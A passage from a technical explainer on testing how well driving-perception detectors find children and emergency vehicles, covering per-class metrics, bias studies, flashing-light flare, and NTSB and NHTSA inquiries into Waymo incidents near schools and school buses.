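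Ignoring these errors makes no difference for CenterPoint. Either it hardly ever labels children correctly, or it puts so many "child" boxes on background objects that precision stays very low. The metric does not show which of these is happening, or whether CenterPoint draws boxes around the children but gives them another label.

### Does CenterPoint find children under another label?

Ma and colleagues also report that CenterPoint has an average recall of 95.5% for all pedestrians. Adults dominate this figure because children make up only about 0.9% of the labelled pedestrians in nuScenes, so it doesn't mean that CenterPoint detects most children and misclassifies them as adults.

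A pooled recall of 95.5% is compatible with any recall for children from 0% to 100%. By the pooled recall formula, CenterPoint's recall for everyone else would be 95.5% if it found every child and 96.4% if it missed every child, and both are plausible. The share of children among the scored objects may differ somewhat from 0.9%, but it would have to exceed 4.5% to rule out the possibility that CenterPoint missed every child.

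Some indirect evidence suggests that CenterPoint does place boxes on many rare objects. MMLF takes its 3D boxes from CenterPoint and uses a camera detector to correct their labels and scores. When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with the correct 2D boxes and labels, the rare-class score rose from 29.2 to 73.6. MMLF cannot add 3D boxes that CenterPoint has not produced, so CenterPoint must have had boxes on a large share of these objects.

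That result is an average over six classes, with no separate figure for children. It may also depend on boxes with very low confidence, which a car would discard. A direct test would count how many children get a box of any class at the car's confidence threshold, much as camera studies of child miss rates do.

### A routine for reading a results table

1. Check the class list and the scoring range. If "child" is missing, find out whether the test merges children into another class or leaves them out.
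2. Read the AP of each class before the mAP. Average the listed values yourself; if the result differs from the published mAP, a class may be missing or the settings may differ.
3. Look up how many examples each class has in the training data and in the test data.
4. Ask for recall and precision at the threshold the car will use.
5. Use a confusion matrix to see which labels the weak classes receive, and add a column for missed objects.
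6. Split the results for each safety-relevant class by distance and by how much of the object is visible.

Example counts help explain a low score and show how much to trust it. CenterPoint scores 30.2 on the rare classes of Argoverse 2 but only 3.5 on those of nuScenes. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of examples in Argoverse 2. Every scored class in Argoverse 2, even the rare ones, has at least 6,000 boxes, enough to count as medium in nuScenes.

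A large benchmark can still have too few test examples of a rare class to measure its recall precisely. The nuScenes validation set contains 150 of the dataset's 1,000 scenes. If children were spread evenly across scenes, it would hold about 310 of the 2,066 "child" boxes. If each child appeared in ten labelled frames, those boxes would show only 31 different children, and missing one more child in all ten frames would lower recall by about 3 points.

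For step 4, *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) is a simple example to follow. Alongside mAP, it reports the number of correct detections, false alarms and missed objects at a confidence threshold of 0.3 and a matching distance of 2 m. Readers can calculate recall and precision from these counts and see how many objects those figures are based on.

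### What a confusion matrix leaves out

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. To build one for LT3D, Ma and colleagues took detections within 2 m of a labelled object from the same branch of the class tree and counted how often each true class received each label. The rare classes were most often confused with the largest class in their branch, which for pedestrians is "adult". Emergency vehicles, for example, were most often labelled "car".

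Their method ignores detections that match no object, and its confusion matrix has no column for objects without a detection. Suppose a test contains 100 children, and the detector labels 10 correctly, labels 50 as adults and misses 40. The matrix would show 17% of the children as "child" and 83% as "adult", because it would leave out the 40 missed children. With a "missed" column, the row would show 10%, 50% and 40%.

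The 2 m matching distance can also produce class confusions that the detector didn't make. A child holding an adult's hand is well within 2 m of the adult, so the adult's box may count as a wrong label for the child. Peri and colleagues suspect a similar effect for bicycles next to cars. Testers can reduce these false confusions by pairing each box with a single object, nearest first, and by checking a sample of the errors by eye.

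Detecting a nearby object can also make a real error less dangerous. Peri and colleagues note that a stroller usually has an adult pushing it, so detecting the adult may be enough for the car to keep clear. A test should count strollers standing alone separately, because there is no adult to detect.

### Distance and occlusion

Distance affects children far more than adults in the LT3D results. The table shows AP for objects nearer and farther than 30 m.

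| Detector | Adult, under 30 m | Adult, over 30 m | Child, under 30 m | Child, over 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 87.4 | 57.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| CCF | 88.8 | 60.8 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| MMLF | 90.2 | 63.9 | 37.0 | 1.5 |

MMLF's overall child AP of 32.1 therefore comes almost entirely from children within 30 m, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 2.2 seconds. The "over 30 m" range covers only 30 to 40 m, because the benchmark stops scoring pedestrians at 40 m, so these results don't measure whether a detector recognises a child at 60 m.

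Accuracy also depends on the number of lidar points on an object. Ma and colleagues split the test objects of each class into two equal halves by point count. MMLF's AP for children is 43.9 on the half with more points and 14.0 on the half with fewer. For adults, it is 93.3 and 80.1.

Testers cannot calculate precision for each level of occlusion, where something else partly hides an object. Annotators record how much of each real object is visible, but a false alarm does not correspond to a real object, so it has no visibility level. Ma and colleagues therefore report recall rather than precision. CenterPoint finds 96.2% of objects that are at least 80% visible and 84.1% of those that are less than 40% visible, so its miss rate rises from 3.8% to 15.9%.

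These occlusion results combine all classes, so they give no separate recall for a child half hidden by a parked car. Splitting them by class would help, but the groups would be very small. Two distance ranges and four visibility levels would divide some 310 "child" boxes into eight groups averaging about 39 boxes, with perhaps four or five different children in each. A table this detailed should show the number of individual children beside every result, and the test team should collect more examples wherever that number is too low to support a conclusion.

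## Testing how well children are detected

The child APs on nuScenes measure whether a detector gives children the right label. Whether the detector finds them at all matters more for safety. Camera studies test this by giving children and adults the same label, "person", and comparing how often a detector misses each group.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pretrained detectors on 8,311 street images from four test sets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Four of the detectors recognise many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. The results below are from the revised version, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

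The datasets had no age labels, so two annotators independently marked each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third person helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely occluded, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. A person counted as detected if a predicted "person" box overlapped the ground-truth box with an IoU above 0.5.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
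|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | General | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
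| **Mean** | | **23.8%** | **43.9%** | **20.1** | **1.8** |

Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults on every dataset. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so it does not come from one unusual design or one city.

A buyer should compare detectors by their child miss rates first, because the size of the gap is a poor basis for choosing one. CSP has the smallest gap but missed half of the children. Faster R-CNN has a wider gap but missed about a quarter of them, so it is the better choice for children as well as adults.

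The study does not compare false alarms. A low miss rate can come with more false alarms, so the ranking in the table would need checking at equal precision before anyone relied on it.

### How 26% becomes 5.9%

The percentages for Faster R-CNN correspond to about 1,023 missed adults and 154 missed children. A test that reported only "pedestrians" would combine them:

pooled miss rate = (1,023 + 154) ÷ (19,524 + 591) = 5.9%

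The pooled miss rate is close to the adult rate of 5.2% because children make up only 2.9% of the people in the test, though they account for 13% of the misses. Missing twice as many children (308 instead of 154) would have raised the pooled rate only to 6.6%.

### Night, rain and a misleading average

Detectors missed both adults and children more often at night. The mean miss rate rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. Faster R-CNN did much better than the mean on children, missing 25.0% by day and 33.8% at night. The night rates are consistent with a sample of only 71 children, so 33.8% means 24 missed children, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

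The gap in miss rate between children and adults was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 points at night, but 20.1 points overall. The overall gap was smaller because a lower share of the children appeared in night images, about 12% compared with about 26% of the adults, as calculated from the published rates. The easier lighting made the detectors look better at finding children. If the same share of children as adults had appeared in night images, the mean child miss rate would be about 47% and the gap about 23 points. Testers should compare children and adults under the same conditions before averaging.

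The mean detection gap between adults and children was about the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3 points). Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias against children, because the gap was no longer significant for three of the four pedestrian detectors in wet weather. But the rain results are consistent with a sample of only 20 children, which is too few for a gap of 12 or 16 points to reach significance, so the loss of significance is not evidence that rain makes detection fairer.

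### What changed after the press coverage

Much of the press coverage is based on the first version of the study. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that detection accuracy was almost 20% higher for adults than for children, and just over 7.5% higher for light-skinned than for dark-skinned pedestrians. Both figures are percentage-point differences.

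The gap for children barely changed in the revision, going from 19.7 to 20.1 points. The skin-tone gap shrank from 7.5 points to 0.4 and was no longer statistically significant. It also changed direction, with light-skinned people missed slightly more often. Anyone citing the study should use the revised figures.

### An earlier finding, with its units corrected

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found that 27 of 33 older detection methods, including all of the 24 best, missed a larger share of children than of adults. Most of the 33 used techniques that predate today's neural networks. The test used the INRIA Person Dataset, which has photographs of people in streets and other urban places. It contained 589 labelled people, of whom 7%, or about 41, were children.

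Miss rates were on average 4 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7 points higher for the best 24 methods. The paper gives the average gap as "0.04 percentage points", but this unit is wrong because the miss rates are fractions between 0 and 1. The paper also reports that children were missed about 1.3 times as often as adults. At that ratio, a gap of 0.04 percentage points would require an adult miss rate of roughly 0.1%, but nine of the methods missed around 30% of people or more.

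This study provides weaker evidence than the later one. All 33 methods were tested on the same 41 or so children, so a few hard-to-detect children could have raised the miss rate for most of the methods at once. A single annotator assigned the ages, and the photographs were not taken from cars. The gap is in the same direction in both studies, but they used different images and calculated the miss rate differently, so the increase in the gap from 4 points to 20 does not mean that detectors have become worse at finding children.

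Brandão also found that PCN, the most accurate method, had one of the more uneven results, with a miss rate for children almost twice that for adults. It still detected more children than the next-best method did.

### Are children missed because they are small?

A 1.2 m child is about 70% as tall in the image as a 1.7 m adult at the same distance, and small objects are harder to detect. Li and colleagues consider this a likely reason detectors miss children more often than adults. They found that all the children, and all the people the detectors missed, had bounding boxes no larger than 400 pixels high and 200 wide. Many adults also have boxes in that range, so the comparison doesn't show whether a detector misses a child more often than an adult of the same size in the image.

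To find out, a tester can sort everyone by pixel height and compare children with adults within each band. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people between 50 and 80 pixels tall and 10% of taller people, whatever their age. If 70% of the children but only 30% of the adults are in the smaller band, the results are:

- children missed = 0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 10% = 31%
- adults missed = 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 19%

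The overall gap between children and adults is 12 points, although age makes no difference within either size band. Any gap within a band would have to come from something other than size. Li and colleagues have released their labels, so other teams could run this comparison without new annotation.

Part of the gap may also come from the matching rule. For example, a child's box might measure 50 × 20 pixels and an adult's 71 × 28. If the detector places both 7 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.48 for the child and 0.60 for the adult, so the child counts as missed and the adult as found. Repeating the test with a required IoU of 0.3 would show how many "missed" children had a box that was only slightly out of place, which a car might still use.

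Comparing children and adults at equal pixel height is right for finding the cause, but it is too lenient as a safety test. A child who looks as tall as an adult in the image is closer to the car, so the car has less time to react. Safety tests should compare the two groups at equal distance. The 50-pixel limit makes this harder because it excludes children at distances where it keeps adults. With the nuScenes front camera, the cutoff would be about 27 m for a 1.2 m child and about 39 m for a 1.7 m adult.

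### Too few children in the training data?

Children are rare in street images, partly because they are at school for much of the day. Brandão suggests that detectors may have adapted too closely to the appearance of adults. Consistent with this, the average gap between adults and children in that study was 10 points for six methods trained on INRIA and Caltech images, and 4 points for 21 methods trained on INRIA alone. But the methods in the two groups also differed in design, so the training images may not be the reason for the larger gap.

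Li and colleagues checked whether the gap depends on how many adults are in the test set. They randomly removed adults until only 20% were left, and the gap hardly changed. The child miss rates stayed exactly the same, and the adult rates moved only slightly because of random sampling. This check leaves the effect of uneven training data open, because removing adults from the test set doesn't alter what the detectors learned.

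To test whether more training examples of children improve their detection, a team could train the same network several times with different numbers of children, keep the total number of people constant, and measure each version on the same test images. If the miss rate for children fell steadily as their share rose, more examples would be worth paying for. If it stayed level, the team should try higher image resolution first.

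### Posture and partly hidden bodies

Children run, crouch and bend down more than adults do, and parked cars hide more of their bodies. A bonnet 1 m high covers roughly 59% of a 1.7 m adult standing behind it and 83% of a 1.2 m child.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured how posture and occlusion affect the detection of 194,909 pedestrians in EuroCity images, all more than 60 pixels tall. They tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a general detector released in 2025. The table shows the average difference in miss rate at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

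| Comparison | Increase in miss rate (points) |
|---|---|
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden, against visible | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, against visible | 12.2 |
| Part of the head hidden, against visible | 4.7 |
| Legs straight and together, against bent or apart | 6.8 |
| Seen from the side, against from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side, against from behind | 6.3 |

People's size in the image does not explain the posture results. When the researchers repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, the differences for posture and viewing angle changed by less than 1.5 points. The occlusion figures are harder to interpret, because someone whose ankle is hidden often has other parts of the body hidden too.

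The dataset has no age labels, so the study can't show how much of the child gap comes from posture or occlusion. It found that bent or spread legs made people easier to detect and a side view made them harder, which are opposite effects for a child running across the road.

Occlusion is unlikely to explain most of the gap in the two studies of children. Li and colleagues left out people who were more than slightly hidden, and Brandão used only people who were close and mostly visible. The gap could therefore be wider in traffic, where children step out between parked cars, than either study found. To test this, researchers need images with age labels and a record of how much of each person is visible, so they can compare half-hidden children with half-hidden adults.

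The tests of YOLOv12 also show that a newer detector is not always better at finding people. At a threshold of 0.25, its small version missed 19.8% of pedestrians, while a Cascade R-CNN model trained specifically on pedestrians missed 5.6%. Changing the threshold made an even larger difference, as the same YOLOv12 model missed 5.9% of people with no threshold and 62.0% at 0.75.

### From research models to driverless cars

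These studies tested detectors on single camera images, not complete driving systems, which usually combine several sensors and record the same child in many frames. A child who is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so misses tend to repeat. Suppose a detector missed 26% of children in each frame. The chance of it missing a child in five frames in a row would be about 0.1% if its errors were independent and 26% if every miss were repeated. The real figure would lie between the two, and only a test on video could measure it.

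Jie Zhang, one of the researchers on the Li study, argued in the King's College London announcement that commercial systems probably have the same bias, because carmakers usually build on the same open-source software. That concern is reasonable, but it isn't based on measurements of commercial systems, and the announcement notes that manufacturers don't publish the details of their pedestrian detection. A buyer can't assume that a commercial system has a gap of 20 points, or that it has none, and should ask the supplier for separate results for children.

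The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the space for the answer is blank.

### The collision near a Santa Monica school

NHTSA sent that request after a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents. In this account, the girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. Police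 said she was crossing away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

No official finding has yet established whether the car's detection of the child was at fault. Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB account confirms the initial speed and the braking but doesn't give the moment of detection or the speed at impact.

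NHTSA's investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), is mainly about whether the car was driving cautiously enough before the girl appeared, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's comparison with a human driver does not settle this, because a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

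The car might have stopped in time if it had been travelling slightly slower. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed it from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it completely from √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph. This calculation relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed, assumes equally hard braking over the same distance, and ignores the girl's own movement. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 12 m before it.

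If Waymo's account is right, a lower miss rate for children would not have prevented this collision, because the girl was hidden from the car's cameras and lidar until she emerged. Recognising the other children nearby might have helped if the planner had slowed the car in response.

The case was still open in late 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists it as ongoing, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from 9 November, mentions the NHTSA investigation but gives no outcome.

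The same report covers a separate NHTSA inquiry about Waymo cars passing school buses that had flashing red lights or extended stop arms. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, but most of the incidents under review happened after the company said the update was complete. NHTSA describes cars that slowed or stopped and then went past, which suggests that they had reacted to the bus or its signals. The agency has not yet determined why they did not keep waiting.

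## Testing how well emergency vehicles are recognised

An ambulance is much bigger than a child, so a detector should be less likely to miss it. Telling an ambulance from other vans is harder than detecting it, and so is seeing whether its lights are flashing, which determines whether the car should give way. School buses raise the same problem, because a car has to stop for one only while it shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. A single camera frame may not show enough to decide whether to give way to an ambulance or stop for a school bus.

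### From "vehicle" to "give way"

A system has to get four steps right:

1. Detect the vehicle and put a box on it.
2. Recognise its type from its markings, colour and roof lights.
3. Work out from several frames whether the lights are flashing.
4. Choose the right response, such as pulling over or waiting.

The success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose a system detects 98% of emergency vehicles, recognises the type of 80% of those, and reads the lights correctly on 90% of the ones it recognises. The planner then gets the right information for 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 71% of emergency vehicles, although a test of detection alone would give a score of 98%.

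Recognising a flashing emergency light takes time because a camera frame may catch it dark. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured a blue emergency light that flashed about 1.3 times a second, or once every 0.77 seconds. If such a light is dark for half of each cycle, a single frame has a 50% chance of catching it dark. At 12 frames a second, five frames in a row span 0.33 seconds, so all five may fall within the dark phase, which lasts 0.38 seconds. Watching a full cycle takes about ten frames, in which a car at 50 km/h covers nearly 11 m. Light bars with several lamps that flash in turn would have a shorter dark phase.

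Turn signals also blink once or twice a second, so the system has to consider the colour and position of a light as well as its rhythm. It must also follow the same vehicle from frame to frame. The labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, which is too long to follow a light that flashes 1.3 times a second, so a team using nuScenes would need the unlabelled frames in between.

A microphone can pick up a siren before the vehicle comes into view, for example when a building hides an ambulance on a side street. The sound doesn't show which vehicle it comes from, and echoes can make its direction hard to judge, so it works best as a cue to slow down and look. Neither nuScenes nor *SearchAD* has sound recordings, so siren detection needs a separate test.

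### Emergency-vehicle AP on nuScenes

The table shows results for the "emergency vehicle" class in LT3D, from Ma and colleagues.

| Detector | Sensors | Car AP | Emergency vehicle AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 60.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepInteraction | Cameras and lidar | 84.9 | 1.5 |
| CMT | Cameras and lidar | 88.6 | 6.9 |
| CenterPoint, shared head | Lidar | 88.1 | 10.3 |
| MMLF (late fusion) | Cameras and lidar | 88.5 | 28.0 |

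The three best detectors score within a point of each other on cars, but their emergency-vehicle scores range from 6.9 to 28.0. CenterPoint's emergency-vehicle score also depends heavily on how its detection heads are set up. The version in the table has one head for all classes. A version with a separate head for each group of classes, which put emergency vehicles in the same group as strollers and debris, scored 0.1.

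Police cars account for 93% of the 687 emergency-vehicle boxes in nuScenes, so a detector could score well on this class without recognising any ambulances. The dataset has no separate label for fire engines.

The test is also small. The 687 boxes come from the 850 scenes with public labels, 150 of which form the validation set. If the boxes were spread evenly across scenes, the validation set would hold about 121 of them, or about twelve vehicles at ten labelled frames each. One or two vehicles could therefore account for CenterPoint outscoring CMT despite having no camera to detect markings or lights.

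Accuracy on emergency vehicles drops more with distance than their size would suggest. MMLF scores 43.1 on emergency vehicles within 30 m and 0.2 on those farther away, compared with 93.5 and 71.4 for cars. An ambulance at 70 km/h and an oncoming car at 50 km/h close a 30 m gap in 0.9 seconds, which leaves the car almost no time to pull over.

Late fusion doesn't help beyond 30 m, where MMLF scores lower than both CMT (4.5) and CenterPoint (0.8). All three scores are too low to be useful in a car. MMLF uses the camera detector's label when camera and lidar disagree, so it may score lowest because the camera detector labels distant police cars "car".

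### Police cars that look like cars

In the LT3D confusion matrix, emergency vehicles most often get the label "car". This is unsurprising when most of them are police cars, which can have the same body as an ordinary car. Lidar measures mainly shape, so a detector needs camera images to recognise the markings and the light bar.

An ambulance seems more likely than a police car to be mistaken for a van or truck. The confusion matrix can't show whether this is true because it combines ambulances and police cars in one class. Testers should separate them, especially if the detector is meant for a country where these vehicles look different from those in the training data.

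The claim that detectors find nearly all emergency vehicles under some label is still an assumption. CenterPoint's average recall of 85.5% for all vehicles can't confirm it, because that figure mostly reflects ordinary cars, just as the pedestrian figure mostly reflects adults.

### Searching for flashing lights in an archive

*SearchAD* includes "active emergency lights" as one of its 90 rare classes, but its benchmark tests image search. A model receives a text query or a few example pictures and ranks every image in the archive by how well it matches. The model doesn't have to draw a box, follow the vehicle over time or finish within 100 ms.

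The best model tested by Embacher and colleagues had a mean AP of 14.3% over all 90 classes, without training on the dataset's labels. A different model had the highest mean AP on the eight "scene" classes, at 26.0%. Those eight include fog, snow and tunnels as well as emergency lights, so their mean doesn't measure how well a model finds the lights.

AP in image search is the average of the precision at each relevant image in the ranking, and it can be very low for a search that is still useful. Suppose ten of the 78,832 images in the test set show active emergency lights, and a model ranks them at positions 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. The precision at each is 1%, so the AP is 1%. But a person who looked through the first 1,000 images, about 1.3% of the test set, would find all ten.

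A low search score therefore suggests that finding more training examples will take a lot of manual checking, but it isn't evidence that a driving detector would miss the lights. Small objects are especially hard to find by search, and a distant light bar covers very few pixels. BLIP2, one of the models, had a mean AP of 13.5% on the largest third of objects and 1.5% on the smallest third.

### How flashing lights disturb cameras

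Emergency lights can make a vehicle harder to detect. Bright light scatters inside a camera lens and produces flare, which changes the colours in the image. To measure the effect, Feldman and colleagues fitted a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for 15 seconds and on for 15 seconds.

The researchers then ran four open-source detectors on every frame. The detectors were trained on COCO, which has no class for emergency vehicles, so the researchers recorded the confidence score for "car". With the lights off, the scores stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, they fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4 for YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In one pair of frames, SSD's score for the car was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

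In a separate recording of a flashing blue light, the confidence scores of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured for the flashes in the laboratory. The scores also became unstable in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone.

How often a detector misses the car depends on the emergency light and the confidence threshold. With the blue light, Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With the red and blue light, it scored the car below 0.4 in about 20% of frames, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car in at least that many.

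Darkness made the effect stronger. In a test with a phone camera 5 m from the car, Faster R-CNN's lowest score with the lights flashing was 0.95 in the brightest daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Both scores would pass a threshold of 0.5, so flashing lights don't always make the detector miss a car.

The researchers combined Faster R-CNN with three open-source trackers, which link detections from one frame to the next, but none made up for the lost detections. They did not test a carmaker's own tracker, which might keep a vehicle in memory for longer, or radar or lidar, which could confirm that the vehicle is still there.

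Existing methods for removing flare made the pictures look better but did little for detection, and they were too slow for driving. The researchers' own system runs detectors on both the original image and a cleaned copy, then combines the results. With YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, it raised the average confidence for cars by 0.20 and the lowest confidence by 0.33, while running at 30 to 50 frames a second. These gains may be smaller on new footage, because the set of 243 YouTube videos used for testing also supplied about 1,000 images for training the flare remover. Higher confidence can also bring more false alarms, so a team would need to check precision before using the system.

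The main experiments used a few ordinary cars with lights bought online, and none used a carmaker's own detector. The results are good evidence that flashing lights can disturb common camera detectors, but they can't show how often this happens in traffic. A team can repeat the basic test cheaply by filming one vehicle with its lights off and on and running its own detector on the footage.

### Crashes with parked emergency vehicles

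Feldman and colleagues began their study because of 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot switched on hit parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The researchers report that investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause, but that the technical causes were unexplained.

Misclassification is unlikely to be the main problem in crashes like these, because a car should brake for any vehicle blocking its lane, whether the label is "ambulance" or "truck". It is more likely that the system detected the vehicle late or not at all, that it detected the vehicle but did not brake, or that the driver did not step in. More than one of these can contribute to the same crash.

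The flashing-light experiments show one way that detection could fail, but they don't establish that it failed in these crashes. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to scenes with flashing emergency lights. This supports their concern but doesn't establish the cause, since a system can detect a vehicle and still respond badly to it. To determine whether the system failed to detect the vehicle or failed to respond properly to it, an investigator would need the car's record of its detections and braking commands in the seconds before the crash.

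### Why driverless cars passed stopped school buses

The evidence on school buses points more towards the later steps. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car with no safety operator passed a school bus's extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 incidents that school year in which Waymo robotaxis drove around stopped school buses, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. A failure rate can't be calculated from this count, because nobody has published how often Waymo's cars waited correctly for a stopped school bus. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's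 defects office, asked the company whether it had done so.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that Waymo planned a voluntary software recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA is reviewing whether the software update adequately fixed the defect, in an inquiry it opened in November 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

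NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, but it then illegally passed the bus.

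The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody was hurt.

The car stopped, so detection had worked. The wording of the question suggests that the software had also recognised a possible school bus but was unsure about the bus or its signals. The remote agent then gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it. The failure was in reading the signals and deciding to drive on, and a human was involved in both. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause.

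Finding the cause of one incident doesn't establish the cause of the others. Cars that slow down and then pass a school bus may have stopped detecting its lights, misread the stop arm or followed a faulty rule about when to move again. Each needs a different fix, and more training images of school buses would help only with the first two.

### Testing each step separately

A test of emergency vehicles should record what happens at each step, so that the team knows what to repair.

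- **Detection:** Film the same vehicles with their lights off and on, by day and at night. Count how many get a box of any vehicle class at the car's confidence threshold, and measure the longest gap in seconds.
- **Type:** Report recall and precision separately for police cars, ambulances and fire engines, at several distances.
- **Light state:** Measure the time from the first visible flash to the correct output. Include parked emergency vehicles with their lights off, ordinary turn signals and the amber lights on tow trucks, to check for false alarms.
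- **Decision:** Give the planner the correct type and light state and check what it does. If the car still drives past a stopped school bus, the fault is in the planner.

School buses need the same four tests, with the stop arm as an extra signal. The decision test should also cover remote assistance, including cases where the remote agent gives the wrong answer while the stop arm is clearly out. The team can then check whether the car waits or drives on.

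## Measuring what added classes do to accuracy

An engineer who adds "child" or "ambulance" to a class list needs to know whether the detector will get worse at finding cars and cyclists. Published results often can't show this, because they compare mAP over a short class list with mAP over a long one, and the two averages cover different classes.

### Fifteen classes on a model car

Wagner, Lehmann and Dorer built a detector for the Audi Autonomous Driving Cup, a student competition with model cars, and described it in *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2019* (Christ and Quint, 2019). The cars had to drive slowly near children and pull over for emergency vehicles. Barbie dolls stood in for adults and children, and a flashing blue light marked an emergency vehicle. The detector's 15 classes also included road features such as stop lines and whole crossings.

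The team trained several networks on 15,343 images, some synthetic, with 38,791 labelled objects. Their preferred network, a Faster R-CNN, reached an mAP of 0.84 at an IoU of 0.5 and ran at 7 frames a second on the car's GTX 1050 Ti graphics card.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that a detector with fewer classes can be considerably more accurate. Their evidence is a network trained only on crossings, which reached an accuracy of 0.987. But 0.84 is an average over 15 classes, and crossings may simply be easier than the rest. Suppose the 15-class network also scored 0.987 on crossings, counted as one class. The other 14 classes would then average

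(15 × 0.84 − 0.987) ÷ 14 = 0.83

which is perfectly plausible. In that case, removing 14 classes would have gained nothing. The crossings might equally have scored 0.80 in the 15-class network, and then the gain would be large. The study gives no per-class figures, so it can't settle the matter. It also doesn't define the "accuracy" of 0.987, which may not be the same measure as mAP.

A comparison on the same images can be unfair too. One team in *Intuitive Surgical SurgToolLoc and SurgVU Challenges Results* (2023) trained the same YOLO model twice to find surgical tools, and its AP was 0.490 with one class and 0.435 with twelve. However, a well-placed box with the wrong name counted as an error only for the twelve-class detector. To compare them fairly, the team would have to relabel all of that detector's predictions as "tool" and score them again.

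### Ten classes against eighteen

Ma and colleagues provide a better comparison. They trained CenterPoint, the lidar detector, on both the ten-class and 18-class versions of nuScenes and published AP for every class. Nine classes are the same in both versions. The 18-class version splits the tenth, "pedestrian", into four classes and adds five more, such as strollers and emergency vehicles.

The researchers tested the original CenterPoint design, which gives each group of similar classes its own small detection head, and a design in which all classes share a single head.

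| Class | Single head, 10 classes | Single head, 18 classes | Change | Grouped heads, 10 classes | Grouped heads, 18 classes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 89.1 | 88.1 | −1.0 | 87.7 | 82.4 | −5.3 |
| Truck | 64.8 | 62.7 | −2.1 | 63.6 | 49.4 | −14.2 |
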